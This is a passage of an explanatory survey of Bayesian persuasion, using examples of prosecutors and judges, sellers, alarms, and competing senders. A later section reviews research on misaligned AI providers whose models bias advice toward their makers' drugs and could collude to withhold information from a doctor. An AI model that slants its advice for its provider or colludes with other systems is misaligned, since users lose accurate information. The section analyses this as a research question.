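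This guarantee is weak because the prosecutor gains nothing by either keeping his promise or breaking it. He could flag 60 people at random without changing the count. If running the test took any money or effort, he would prefer to flag people at random, and a judge who realised this would ignore his reports.

A used-car seller with the same numbers can't be trusted. Thirty of her hundred cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. She earns 2 from any car she sells, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. With full commitment, she would pass all 30 good cars and 30 bad ones. But if the buyer sees only that 60 cars pass, she can fail every good car and pass 60 bad ones. She makes just as many sales and keeps the good cars, so her payoff rises from 120 to 150. The buyer anticipates that any message that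 led him to buy would tempt her to swap good cars for bad ones, so he never buys, whatever rule she announces.

A school in the same position can be trusted because it earns 2 for placing a strong student and only 1 for placing a weak one. If it failed the 30 strong students and passed 60 weak ones, its payoff would fall from 90 to 60.

The car seller fails because she is least eager to sell the cars that the buyer most wants. The school, by contrast, is more eager to place a student the more the employer wants to hire that student. Counting messages therefore works well as a check on a sender who at least mildly prefers the receiver to be right, but it doesn't work at all on a sender who prefers the receiver to be wrong.

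### A sender who already knows something

So far the prosecutor has chosen his test before learning anything about the defendant. But a drug company has usually seen animal studies and its own early results before it chooses a trial, so its choice may reveal some of what it knows.

If the prosecutor has seen evidence the judge hasn't, she can't interpret a test result without a view about why he chose the test. Suppose his evidence puts the probability of guilt at 0.4 in half of all cases and at 0.2 in the other half. If the judge thinks he orders the usual test only when his case is strong, a "guilty" result raises her probability of guilt to 0.61. If she thinks he orders it only when his case is weak, the same result raises it to just 0.37, and she acquits.

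In the extreme case, the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty when he chooses the test. Titova and Zhang report a result by Koessler and Skreta that an outcome can arise in equilibrium if the receiver is willing to follow the recommendations and the sender does at least as well in every state as he would by revealing it. In the court example, every guilty defendant must be convicted, along with anywhere from none to three-sevenths of the innocent ones, so the conviction rate can be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. At the upper end, the prosecutor orders the usual test whether or not the defendant is guilty, because the judge would take any other choice as a sign of innocence. At the lower end, the judge expects a decisive test whenever the defendant is guilty, so she would infer innocence from anything weaker.

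A sender with private knowledge can thus still get his best outcome, but is no longer guaranteed it. His knowledge can also help the receiver, because a sender with a strong case has more reason to invite scrutiny. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) shows that this depends on what the evidence costs. If good news is not much more expensive to produce than bad news, senders with more favorable private information choose more informative tests to set themselves apart from those with less favorable information. The receiver then learns more than she would if she could see the sender's private information directly. A drug company meets this cost condition because it has to pay for further treatment when a trial patient doesn't recover.

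If good news costs the sender much more than bad news, informative tests cost most for the senders who expect to succeed. Jiang's example is an entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for each feature that works. Strong and weak senders may then choose the same test, and in some equilibria that test is less informative than the one an uninformed sender would choose.

### A receiver who has to learn the rule

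Sood and Best's sender had to leave a margin above the action threshold because the receiver knew his rule only from past cases. An AI model with fixed weights is in a similar position, because fixing the weights settles how it will report but doesn't reveal the rule. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who finds out the true state after each decision and uses the proportions she has counted so far as her posteriors.

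They prove a limit on how much this costs the sender. When his payoff lies between 0 and 1 and the receiver has seen about k cases, his expected loss from her ignorance is at most the sum, over his messages, of

√(p/k) × (ν/d).

Here p is the probability of the message, d is the distance between the posterior it should produce and the nearest belief at which the receiver would change her action, and ν measures how uncertain she remains at that posterior. A message that reveals the state with certainty has ν = 0 and adds nothing.

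The prosecutor's textbook rule puts the judge exactly on her threshold, so d is 0 and the formula gives him no guarantee. If he flags 40 percent of innocent people instead of 43, the formula guarantees a loss of no more than five percentage points, but only after about 195,000 cases. If he flags 20 percent, the posterior is 0.68 and the same guarantee takes about 1,200 cases. These are worst-case figures, and the judge would probably learn much faster, but the gap between them shows how much harder it is to learn a rule that puts her close to her threshold.

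The number of messages also matters. The receiver learns about only one message from each case, so she gets little experience of any one message when a rule spreads its cases evenly over many. Probine and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the sender needs more messages as the number of states grows, and show that the number of cases the receiver must see grows too.

They also search numerically for rules that work well while the receiver is still learning. In their test problem, a planner sends safety alerts to people who have their own reasons for going into a dangerous area. The rules they find use fewer kinds of alert than the textbook solution and make it clearer what each alert should lead people to do.

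The need to be understood can therefore make a sender more candid. Once the judge has learned his rule, a prosecutor who flags only 20 percent of innocent people wins convictions in 44 percent of cases, and the judge is right about 86 percent of defendants instead of 70 percent.

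## Can a truthful reporting rule delay a decision?

Until now the state has been fixed and the receiver has decided once. But a machine that works today may break tomorrow, so its owner has to choose when to act as well as what to do. A sender who sets his reporting rule at the start can use it to make the owner act later.

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) introduced the standard model. In its motivating story, as retold in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a researcher works at her desk until she thinks it likely enough that an email has arrived, then stops to check. The problem is to decide when her computer should beep if the aim is to keep her working. Beeping as soon as each email arrives may keep her working longer than never beeping, because silence then means that she has nothing to read. Delaying the beep keeps her working even longer.

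### An alarm that sounds late

The same model fits a machine that starts out sound and develops a permanent fault at a random moment. The fault arrives at a rate of 0.1 a day, so it takes ten days on average. The owner can't see the fault, but a contractor can, and he earns a fee for every day the machine runs, sound or faulty. The owner gains 1 for each day the machine runs while sound and loses 1 for each day it runs while faulty, so she stops it once her probability of a fault goes above 0.5.

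If the contractor reports nothing, the owner stops when the probability that the fault has arisen reaches 0.5. That probability is 1 − e^(−0.1t) by day t, so she stops at t = ln 2/0.1, or about 6.9 days. If the contractor instead installs an alarm that sounds as soon as the fault arises, she works until she hears it, which takes ten days on average.

Suppose he installs an alarm that sounds exactly 6.9 days after the fault, and tells her about the delay. She works until it sounds, on average 10 + 6.9 = 16.9 days.

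For the first 6.9 days this alarm can't sound, so she learns nothing from silence, and her belief that the machine has failed climbs to 0.5 as it would without an alarm. After that, she can infer from silence that the machine was sound 6.9 days ago, but not whether it has failed since. A sound machine is as likely to fail on one day as on any other, however long it has run, so the probability that it has failed in the last 6.9 days is 1 − e^(−0.693), or 0.5. Her belief therefore stays at 0.5 for as long as the alarm is silent.

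She has no reason to stop earlier, because her estimate of 0.5 already accounts for the delay. A day's work has a positive expected value before day 6.9 and an expected value of zero after it. As in the court example, a small concession breaks the tie, so if the delay is 6.8 days, she strictly prefers to continue.

The alarm leaves her no better off than having no reports, just as the prosecutor's report left the judge no better off. With the alarm, she works an average of ten sound days and 6.9 faulty ones, a net gain of 3.1. With no reports, she would work an average of five sound days and 1.9 faulty ones, also a net gain of 3.1. An immediate alarm would give her a net gain of 10.

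No truthful rule can keep the machine running for more than 16.9 days on average. The fault arrives after ten days on average, so she can't average more than ten sound days. If she ignores the reports, she can still average 3.1 more sound days than faulty ones, so she never accepts a rule that gives her more than 6.9 faulty days on average.

The delay she will tolerate depends on how sure she needs to be before she stops.

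| Stopping threshold | Days worked with no reports | With an immediate alarm | With the longest delay she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 10 | 16.9 |
| 0.9 | 23.0 | 10 | 33.0 |

Compared with an immediate alarm, the contractor gains about one extra day if the owner stops at the first real suspicion and 23 days if the owner demands near-certainty.

Ely also works out the payoff when the contractor values early days more than late ones. At a discount rate of 0.1 a day, silence and an immediate alarm are each worth five days' fees to him today, and the late alarm is worth 7.5. Ely considers another rule, in which a beep sounds at once but only for some emails, chosen at random. If emails keep arriving at 0.1 a day and the researcher checks once the probability of a waiting email reaches 0.5, this rule keeps her working longest when roughly four emails in five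 trigger a beep. She then works for about 11.7 days on average, much less than if every email were announced late.

The contractor doesn't need the timer. Once the owner's belief has reached 0.5, another day without news would raise it to 0.548. So each day he checks the machine and, if he finds a fault, reveals it with a probability of 17 percent. Her belief jumps to 1 if he reports a fault and falls back to 0.5 if he doesn't, and the machine again runs for 16.9 days on average. Hörner and Skrzypacz call such a strategy *greedy*, meaning that each day the sender gets the most he can from that day while revealing as little as possible. He needs to commit only to that day's reporting rule, because he would choose the same rule again tomorrow.

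They report a theorem by Renault, Solan and Vieille that greed is optimal in an endlessly repeated problem of this kind whenever the state has two values and changes at constant rates. Greed may not be optimal if the receiver's threshold changes. Adapting one of their examples, suppose a project is good with probability 0.2, and an investor needs a probability of 0.8 to invest this year. Next year she will need either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. A greedy adviser reports now, persuades her one time in four, and gets an average of 0.5 years of investment over the two years. If he waits, she may invest next year without any report, and if she doesn't, he can still report then, so he gets an average of 0.625 years.

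### A promise to tell her later

Ely's receiver looks only at the present. A receiver who plans ahead may accept a loss now if she expects valuable information later, so a sender can offer her future reports as a reward for waiting. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies this with a regulator deciding when to recall a drug and a company that wants the recall to happen later than she does.

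Their argument is easiest to see in a two-month example. Suppose the regulator thinks the drug is harmful with probability 0.75. She can recall it now or in a month, and a recall is final. Leaving it on sale this month is worth 1 to her if it is safe and −1 if it is harmful. Next month doctors will start prescribing it to sicker patients, so these values double to 2 and −2. The company earns the same from each month of sales and wants to keep selling whether or not the drug is safe.

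If the company commits today to reveal the truth at the end of the month, the regulator expects to lose 0.5 by waiting. But she expects to gain 0.5 in the second month, when she will leave the drug on sale only if it is safe. The expected gain offsets the expected loss, so she is just willing to wait, and the company gets 1.25 months of sales on average.

Without that commitment, the regulator can't rely on the promise. In the second month, the company would do better with the prosecutor's rule, which clears every safe drug and a third of the harmful ones. Knowing this, the regulator expects to gain nothing next month, so she won't accept a loss now. To prevent an immediate recall, the company has to run a test today that proves harm half the time and otherwise lowers her belief to 0.5. It then sells for both months half the time, or one month on average. In either case, the regulator does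 no better than by recalling the drug at once.

In Orlov and colleagues' full model, public news about the drug's risk moves up and down at random. A company that can commit to future tests says nothing until the public risk reaches a set level, and then reveals everything. A company that can't commit, and whose interests differ widely from the regulator's, "pipets" information: whenever the regulator is about to act, it releases just enough to keep her indifferent between acting and waiting, with some chance of revealing that the drug is harmful. The regulator gains nothing from these disclosures, although each is accurate and may change what she does.

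When the two sides' interests are closer, the company may keep its promise without being bound to. Suppose it would lose more in lawsuits from the sicker patients than it earns by selling to them. Like the regulator, it would then want a harmful drug off the market next month, so it would reveal the truth even if it hadn't promised to. If the initial probability of harm is 0.7, the regulator expects to lose 0.4 this month and gain 0.6 next month, so she expects to come out ahead. She still hears the news later than she would like, and if it is bad she will wish she had acted sooner.

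Orlov and colleagues suggest that one reason drug companies hand trials to outside research firms is to commit themselves to future tests, which is valuable to a company with a strong bias. Their model predicts that outsourced trials are more informative on average than in-house ones but come considerably later.

The results reverse when the sender wants the receiver to act sooner. A product manager who wants an early launch would like to give the head of the firm a little encouraging information and then keep quiet. But if he can't commit to keeping quiet, she knows he will be tempted to release more, so she waits for it. This gives him a reason to release it sooner, and in equilibrium he reveals everything at once. For some starting beliefs, he ends up worse off than he would be with no information to give.

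*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) shows that a sender who wants delay can replace one long commitment with a series of very short ones. In the two-month example, the company still gets its 1.25 months if it commits each morning only to what it will report the next day. If the drug is safe, each day's test has some chance of proving it. As the days pass without such proof, the regulator's probability of harm rises to 0.83 halfway through the month and 0.98 on the last day. But she also has less time left to wait for the final answer, so she stays just willing to wait. By the last day the company has almost nothing left to hide, so a one-day promise is enough.

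Gradual good news thus serves the same purpose as a distant promise. The theorem does not settle the question for Orlov and colleagues' company, because Koh and colleagues' framework does not cover randomly changing public conditions combined with limited commitment.

Koh and colleagues also study a trial that takes time. Their jury is impatient, and their prosecutor values both a conviction and a long trial. The jury won't wait for his usual test because it leaves them no better off, so he has to give them enough extra information to make waiting worthwhile. If he cares most about delay in the cases he wins, he searches for an alibi. The search may clear innocent defendants, and the longer no alibi turns up, the more the jury believes in guilt, until they convict. If he wants his convictions early, he searches for fingerprints, which can prove guilt at any moment. While none turn up, the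 jury's belief in guilt slowly falls.

### Moving the goalposts

A sender can also use the receiver's past effort to keep her going. Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the Goalposts*, consider a worker who doesn't know how much effort her task needs. Her principal knows and wants her to keep working. His best rule begins with a disclosure that makes her optimistic enough to start. If the task is hard, he tells her only after she has done enough that the rest is worth finishing.

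Suppose an easy task takes four weeks and a hard one takes ten, and finishing either is worth seven weeks of effort to a worker. She would never knowingly start a hard task, but after three weeks of work it has only seven weeks left. If she learns then that the task is hard, she is just willing to finish it, because she can't recover the three weeks she has already spent.

She can foresee all this. If she starts, she gains three weeks' worth of effort when the task is easy and loses three when it is hard, so she starts only if the probability of a hard task is at most 0.5. If it is 0.7, the principal has to tell her immediately about four-sevenths of the hard tasks, which she turns down. She starts and finishes all the remaining tasks, half of which are hard. These hard tasks make up 30 percent of all tasks, and the principal gets them finished even though she would have refused them had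 she known the truth. On average, she gains nothing.

The rule depends on what the principal can commit to. In Ely and Szydlowski's version, the worker's belief jumps suddenly, which Koh and colleagues call "teleporting" the goalposts. They show that a principal with limited commitment does better by "inching" the goalposts, so that the worker's belief changes gradually.

### What the owner has to know

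The late alarm works as described only if the owner knows how long the delay is. If she assumes that the alarm goes off as soon as a fault occurs, she takes every silent day as proof that the machine is working properly. A contractor who has secretly set the delay to 60 days then keeps the machine running for 70 days on average, including 60 days when it is faulty.

She also has to know the fault rate. If she thinks it is 0.12 a day when it is really 0.1, her belief passes 0.5 after 5.8 days, and she stops before a 6.9-day alarm could sound. A contractor who knows her opinion shortens the delay to 5.8 days. If she thinks the rate is only 0.08, he can lengthen the delay to 8.7 days. Her average net gain is then 1.3, compared with 2.9 if she had no reports. She is worse off with the alarm, even though it follows its announced rule exactly, because she underestimates the chance of a fault within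 8.7 days.

Inspections that the contractor doesn't control shorten the delay. Suppose an inspector examines the machine every ten days and always finds a fault if there is one. If the alarm is still 6.9 days late, the owner learns of a fault after 5.1 days on average, from the alarm or the inspector, whichever comes first. If the inspector comes every five days, the average falls to 2.7 days. The contractor then has no use for an alarm, because the owner's belief that there is a fault never rises above 0.39 between visits. The owner's net gain, before she pays the inspector, rises from 3.1 to 4.9 with inspections every ten days and to 7.3 with inspections every five.

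Outside information can also change when the sender chooses to speak. In *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study a sender who wants a receiver to accept an offer before a deadline, while the receiver also gets news from elsewhere. Early on, the receiver has good reason to wait for more of that news. As the deadline approaches, she has less to wait for and becomes easier to persuade, so the sender has an incentive to keep her uncertain at first and make his case near the end.

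## Does competition between senders bring out the full truth?

So far, one sender has designed all the evidence. Suppose the defendants also have a lawyer, who wants them all acquitted and can commission his own tests. The prosecutor orders his usual test, which flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants in every hundred. If the lawyer orders no tests, the judge convicts all 60.

The lawyer does much better with a test that proves the guilt of 4 percent of guilty people and reveals nothing about anyone else. The test proves guilt for 1.2 of the 60 people flagged, and the judge convicts them. Of the other 58.8, only 28.8 are guilty, or 49 percent, so the judge acquits them all. This cuts the conviction rate from 60 percent to 1.2 percent.

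The prosecutor would then want a test that flags slightly fewer innocent people, the lawyer would want to answer that one, and so on. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, identify the possible equilibria, in which no sender can gain by changing his own test while the others keep theirs. The judge can hold a belief in equilibrium only if neither side would gain by further testing the people it applies to. The prosecutor would order another test at any belief between 0 and 0.5, because splitting it into 0 and 0.5 wins him some convictions. The lawyer would order one at any belief from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. That leaves only 0 and 1, so the judge learns the truth about everyone and convicts 30 percent.

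### Adding information but never removing it

The lawyer succeeds because he can add to what the prosecutor reveals, and the prosecutor can't remove what he adds. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that, whatever the other senders disclose, each sender can raise the total information to any more informative level. A sender may have to tie his test to the others' tests to do this, for example by testing only the people the prosecutor has flagged.

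Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for competing senders to disclose at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Without it, competition can increase or reduce disclosure. To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose competing senders disclosed less than they would if they colluded. They would collude on the fuller disclosure only if it raised their total payoff, so at least one of them must gain from it, and the condition lets him bring it about alone.

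"No less" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because two outcomes may each provide information that the other doesn't. In a medical version of an example from the 2016 paper, a patient must choose between two drugs, and the right one is worth 1 to her. She must also decide when to take it. Either morning or evening is best and worth an additional 0.01, while noon is a compromise worth two-thirds of that. Two advisers each earn a fee only if she takes the right drug at noon. If they colluded, they would tell her which drug is right and nothing about timing, and she would get about 1.007. But if both reveal only the best time, she never chooses noon. Neither adviser then earns anything, and neither can withdraw what the other has disclosed. This is also an equilibrium, and it gives her only 0.51.

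Full disclosure is always an equilibrium when there are two or more senders, even if all of them would prefer silence, because once one sender reveals everything, the others can't change what the judge learns. With a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. With two prosecutors there are many others, including the single-prosecutor outcome in which the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, and both prosecutors prefer that one to full disclosure. Adding a second sender with the same aims therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge learns more.

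Between these extremes, competition brings out what the senders disagree about but may not reveal what they both want to hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine the trial of a confessed terrorist, in which the judge must decide whether interrogators obtained the confession legally. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, but both also want to keep terrorist organisations from learning how interrogators work. If both sides care moderately about secrecy, the judge's belief that the confession was legal might end at 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0 or 1. Starting from a prior of 0.3, she would then decide 75 percent of cases correctly, compared with 70 percent without evidence.

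Their advertising example follows the same pattern. Two firms sell rival products. Both products are poor, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. The consumer always learns whether the products differ in quality, since one firm gains from revealing this. If they don't differ, she may never learn whether both are good or both are poor, because both firms benefit when she thinks well of both products.

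### Senders who work separately

Rival experts often can't tie their tests to each other's results. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders whose tests err independently and whose interests are exactly opposed, as in court. When there are only two possible states, the receiver learns the truth in every equilibrium, unless the senders don't care what she believes.

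Each sender could reveal everything himself, so he never accepts less than full disclosure would give him. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each must get exactly that amount. If any doubt remained, at least one sender could get more than that amount by using a test that occasionally gives a near-conclusive result and otherwise shifts the receiver's belief slightly in his favour. The lawyer's 4 percent test does this, and it works even though he orders it without knowing whom the prosecutor has flagged.

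When there are more than two states and a finite list of actions, the receiver almost always learns enough to choose her best action, though not necessarily the exact state. Ravindran and Cui find that a version of the result holds even if each sender has only one basic test, as long as he can repeat it as often as he likes. An example is a company that can choose only how many clinical trials to run. If the senders have very few tests to choose from, the result fails, and adding competition can even leave the receiver with less information.

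All these receivers read everything without effort, so no sender can distract them from a rival's evidence. In *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, Perego and Yuksel (2021) consider people who must choose what political information to acquire. Competing news providers then specialise, offering relatively less information on issues of common interest and relatively more on issues where people's preferences differ, and policy outcomes become less efficient.

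Competing senders may struggle to work out what to do. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) study senders who report independently and may have any mixture of interests. A lone sender can find his best rule with a linear program, but finding the best reply to just one rival is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Finding a close approximation is also NP-hard. Each of the rival's messages leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the sender is in effect using one rule to persuade many receivers with different priors.

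Finding an equilibrium is also hard if the receiver has tied best actions in some state, even with two senders, two states and four actions. When she has a single best action in every state, a fully revealing equilibrium is easy to construct, even if each sender has only a few messages. Suppose there are 100 actions, numbered 00 to 99, and three senders with ten messages each. One sender reports the first digit of the best action, another reports the second digit, and the third reports the last digit of the sum of those two digits. Any two reports determine the third, so no sender can hide anything by changing his rule.

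Senders may prefer an outcome other than full disclosure, though. Hossain and colleagues generated 1,250 random games with two or four senders, trained neural networks to approximate the senders' payoffs, and searched for sets of reporting rules in which no sender could gain by slightly changing their own. The rules they found typically gave every sender a higher payoff than full disclosure would. A sender might still have gained from a larger change, so these rules need not be true equilibria. But real senders who adjust their rules a little at a time could settle on rules like these, which fall well short of full disclosure.

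### Several misaligned AI providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) asks whether competition could give a user the benefits of an aligned AI when no single provider offers one. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its model responds at every point in a conversation. The user knows these rules and may have information that the models lack. She questions the models over several rounds and then acts. The providers care about what she does, whichever model she relied on.

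The central condition, which Collina and colleagues call *market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, plus a constant, lies within a small distance ε of the user's payoff for every action in every state. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, but nobody has to know what they are.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical models built by rival drug makers. Suppose there are three makers with one drug each, and each model's payoff is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. The simple average of the three payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The 0.1 is the same for every drug, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and ε is zero. If the third maker has no model, the average of the other two payoffs adds 0.15 to the patient's benefit for their makers' drugs and nothing for the third. The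 best constant leaves an error of 0.075 in each direction, so ε is 0.075.

By the first theorem, if a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user exactly which action is best, then in every equilibrium she gets within 2ε of what that AI would give her.

1. Take any equilibrium and imagine that one provider switches to the rule a perfectly aligned AI would use. The user learns her best action and takes it, whichever provider has switched.
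2. No provider wants to switch, so each one's equilibrium payoff is at least what it would get if the user took her best action.
3. The same must be true of the weighted average of their payoffs. That average tracks the user's own payoff to within ε, so she can't be more than 2ε below her best.

The doctor loses nothing when all three drug makers are present, and at most 0.15 when the third is missing. But she has to know every model's rule, question the models in the best possible way, and update without error.

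The second theorem makes a weaker assumption about the aligned AI, which needs to teach her only roughly what each action is worth. But she must commit to a fixed way of behaving. In each round she honestly reports how much she expects from each action, and at the end she chooses at random, with better actions more likely. Because her choice is random, a small difference in what she learns makes only a small difference to what she does. The theorem also requires her information and the models' to overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less valuable.

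Her shortfall now includes an error that shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions, the paper's formulas require about 600 trillion rounds to bring her error about each action's value below 0.1 with 99 percent probability. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of ordinary length.

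In the third theorem, the user evaluates every provider in advance and signs up with the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. She again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, this time without any assumption about how much such an AI could teach her. If she were doing worse than that, any provider could win her over by adopting the aligned AI's rule. The outcome would be the same whichever provider did so, and the averaging argument applies as before. However, she has to measure each provider's value to her correctly, which is hard when misaligned advice might look good in a short trial.

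Market alignment is not enough if the providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a court in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge acquits when she is indifferent. The prosecutor's and the lawyer's payoffs add up exactly to hers, but each designs his evidence as if he were the only sender. The prosecutor orders no test, because the judge would convict everyone by default. The lawyer orders a test that returns "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. The judge acquits that group and convicts the rest, so she is right in two-thirds of cases, the same as with no evidence. If the prosecutor had taken the lawyer's test into account, he would have wanted to order one of his own.

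### How well do mixtures of models match people?

Collina and colleagues test whether a weighted mixture of models comes closer to a person's preferences than any one model does. In one experiment, they used 1,000 moral scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset for testing models' ethical judgments. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to answer as an ordinary person with common sense, scored each scenario from 0 to 100, and these scores stood in for the human's. They then had another model write 100 rephrasings of the prompt and treated the scores from each rephrasing as those of a separate AI. They chose the weights using four-fifths of the scenarios and measured the error on the rest.

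With all 100 AIs available, the best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single AI's. The reduction was about 75 percent for film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the target was real viewers' average rating. The results were similar when the researchers started from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, or fans of different genres for the films.

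The opinion-poll test used answers to Pew Research surveys and the answer distributions of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each set of questions, the best mixture of models again matched a person's answers more closely than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than its parts. They don't show that ε is small, because mean squared error averages over many cases and the theorems depend on the worst case. The moral-scenario test was also an easy one, because the "human" and all the AIs were the same model under slightly different prompts, so any bias built into that model would have been in the target too.

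On the film ratings, the simple average of the 100 AIs did worse than the best single AI. If the AIs' ratings had been scattered independently around the viewers' ratings, their errors would largely have cancelled out in the average. The AIs evidently had errors in common. The fitted weights could correct for some of these, but only because the researchers had human ratings to fit the weights to.

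Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one provider. They used three payoff tables, two invented and one built from the film ratings, with up to five or six providers. Each provider began with the rule it would choose if it had no rivals. The providers then took turns offering the user something better whenever they would gain by being chosen, until none could gain from another offer.

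The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical limit, even in the worst equilibrium. In some cases with ε above zero it was exactly at the limit, so the loss of 2ε can occur. In most cases, adding a second provider substantially raised her payoff in the worst equilibrium. But the simulated providers had to give one fixed recommendation for each state, which excluded the randomised rules that the prosecutor relies on. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how well competition restrains such rules.

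### Shared bias and collusion

Drug makers' biases cancel out only when each maker favours a different drug. Suppose they all also gain 0.3 whenever a patient takes any drug instead of none. Every weighted average of their payoffs then includes the full 0.3, however many makers join. The best constant can only halve this error, so ε is at least 0.15, and under the theorems the doctor could lose 0.3. The three makers' own-drug bonuses cause a milder version of the same problem, since their average adds 0.1 for any drug and nothing for no treatment.

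Collina and colleagues prove that market alignment is likely in one setting. If every provider tries to match the user's preferences but makes random errors, the simple average of many providers' preferences will be close to the user's. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which rules out a shared bias. Getting close can also take many providers. With ten actions and 100 states, their formula requires about 2,120 to make ε at most 0.05 with 95 percent probability. Today's leading models come from a handful of companies that use similar data and methods, so their errors may well be biased in the same direction. The paper leaves open how to audit a group of real models for market alignment.

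The theorems cover every arrangement that no provider would gain by leaving on its own. The model doesn't include side payments or threats of later retaliation, so the theorems don't cover collusion that depends on them.

Such an agreement is harmless if the simple average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's, since whatever maximises their total also maximises her payoff. It can do harm if the match depends on unequal weights. Suppose there are two drugs, and maker A earns a bonus of 0.6 when its own drug is prescribed, while maker B earns 0.2. Weights of one-quarter on A and three-quarters on B cancel the biases, so if the makers compete, the doctor prescribes the better drug in every equilibrium. If they instead maximise their total payoff, they want her to prescribe A's drug unless B's is better by more than 0.2. A could then pay B not to reveal which drug is better in close cases.

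Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. They acknowledge that it assumes providers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game, although Hossain and colleagues showed that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. They also note that commitment describes today's models, whose weights stay fixed after training, better than it would describe agents that keep changing as they interact with users. Communication with such agents might be closer to cheap talk, in which case the theorems would no longer apply.

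## What can the receiver gain by setting conditions?

If the judge has no rival sender to force the prosecutor to reveal more, she can still act before he chooses his test. Suppose she makes a binding announcement that she will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least T, where T is higher than the 0.5 threshold implied by her own payoffs.

The prosecutor then treats T as her threshold, so she convicts a share 0.3/T of defendants, including everyone who is guilty. Her only mistakes are the innocent people she convicts, a share 0.3/T − 0.3 of all defendants. Her accuracy is therefore

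1 − (0.3/T − 0.3) = 1.3 − 0.3/T.

| Posterior she insists on (T) | Conviction rate | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 30 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 3.3 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 100% |

This judge gains from the report because she applies a threshold of 0.9 while still counting both kinds of error equally, whereas a judge whose own values put her threshold at 0.9 gains nothing.

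### Keeping the promise

Suppose the judge has promised to convict only on certain proof, but the prosecutor orders a test whose "guilty" result raises her probability of guilt only to 0.9. If the result is "guilty" and she keeps her promise, she acquits someone who is nine times as likely to be guilty as innocent. Over many such cases, she would be right 70 percent of the time if she kept her promise and 96.7 percent of the time if she broke it. A prosecutor who expects her to convict at 0.9 will also expect her to convict at 0.8 and at 0.6, so he will go back to a test that raises the probability only to 0.5.

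The judge loses nothing by refusing the prosecutor's usual test, because it leaves her no better off than having no test. The closer he comes to what she asked for, the more she would lose by refusing, so her threat to refuse is least believable when he has almost complied.

A statute can hold her to the promise by fixing the standard of proof, or an appeal court can do so by overturning convictions that fall short of it. A legislature that counts both errors equally can also appoint a judge who considers wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals. With a judge whose own threshold is 0.9, 96.7 percent of verdicts are correct, compared with 70 percent with a judge who shares the legislature's views.

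The judge can also demand too much certainty. If the best available test flags one in a hundred innocent people, a "guilty" result can't raise her probability that the defendant is guilty above 0.977. If she insists on certainty, she convicts nobody and is right 70 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent if she insists on 0.97.

A quota may be easier to enforce than a standard of belief, because outsiders can count convictions. In *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021) begin with a professor who praises two students equally until the hiring committee tells him it can interview only one. He then admits that one is a bit stronger. They prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter limit on how often the receiver may act never hurts her if two conditions hold. The limit must still let her act correctly if she knew the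 truth, and the sender must gain more from her acting when it is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose the judge may convict at most 40 of the 100 defendants, and the prosecutor slightly prefers convicting the guilty. If he flagged 60 people as usual, she would have to pick 40 of them at random, and on average ten guilty people would go free. He does better to flag the 30 guilty people and only ten innocent ones. The judge then decides 90 percent of cases correctly, the same share as if she had promised to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.75.

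If the buyer can take only 40 cars, the used-car seller who would rather keep her good cars passes 20 good ones and 20 bad ones, so he gains nothing from the limit. Su and colleagues give an example with three states in which a tighter limit hurts the receiver even though the sender's preferences lean toward the receiver's.

The effort of reading a report can protect the judge in the same way as a binding promise to ignore reports that tell her too little. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) studies a receiver for whom processing information takes effort. A lone sender can't use his textbook rule on her, because she has no reason to read a report that doesn't improve her decisions, but he still reveals less than full information. In a simplified version, suppose the effort of reading each report is as bad for the judge as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. The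 prosecutor must then raise her accuracy from 70 to 75 percent to get his reports read. The judge is no better off after accounting for her effort, but of every hundred defendants, 25 are wrongly convicted instead of 30.

### Who proposes first

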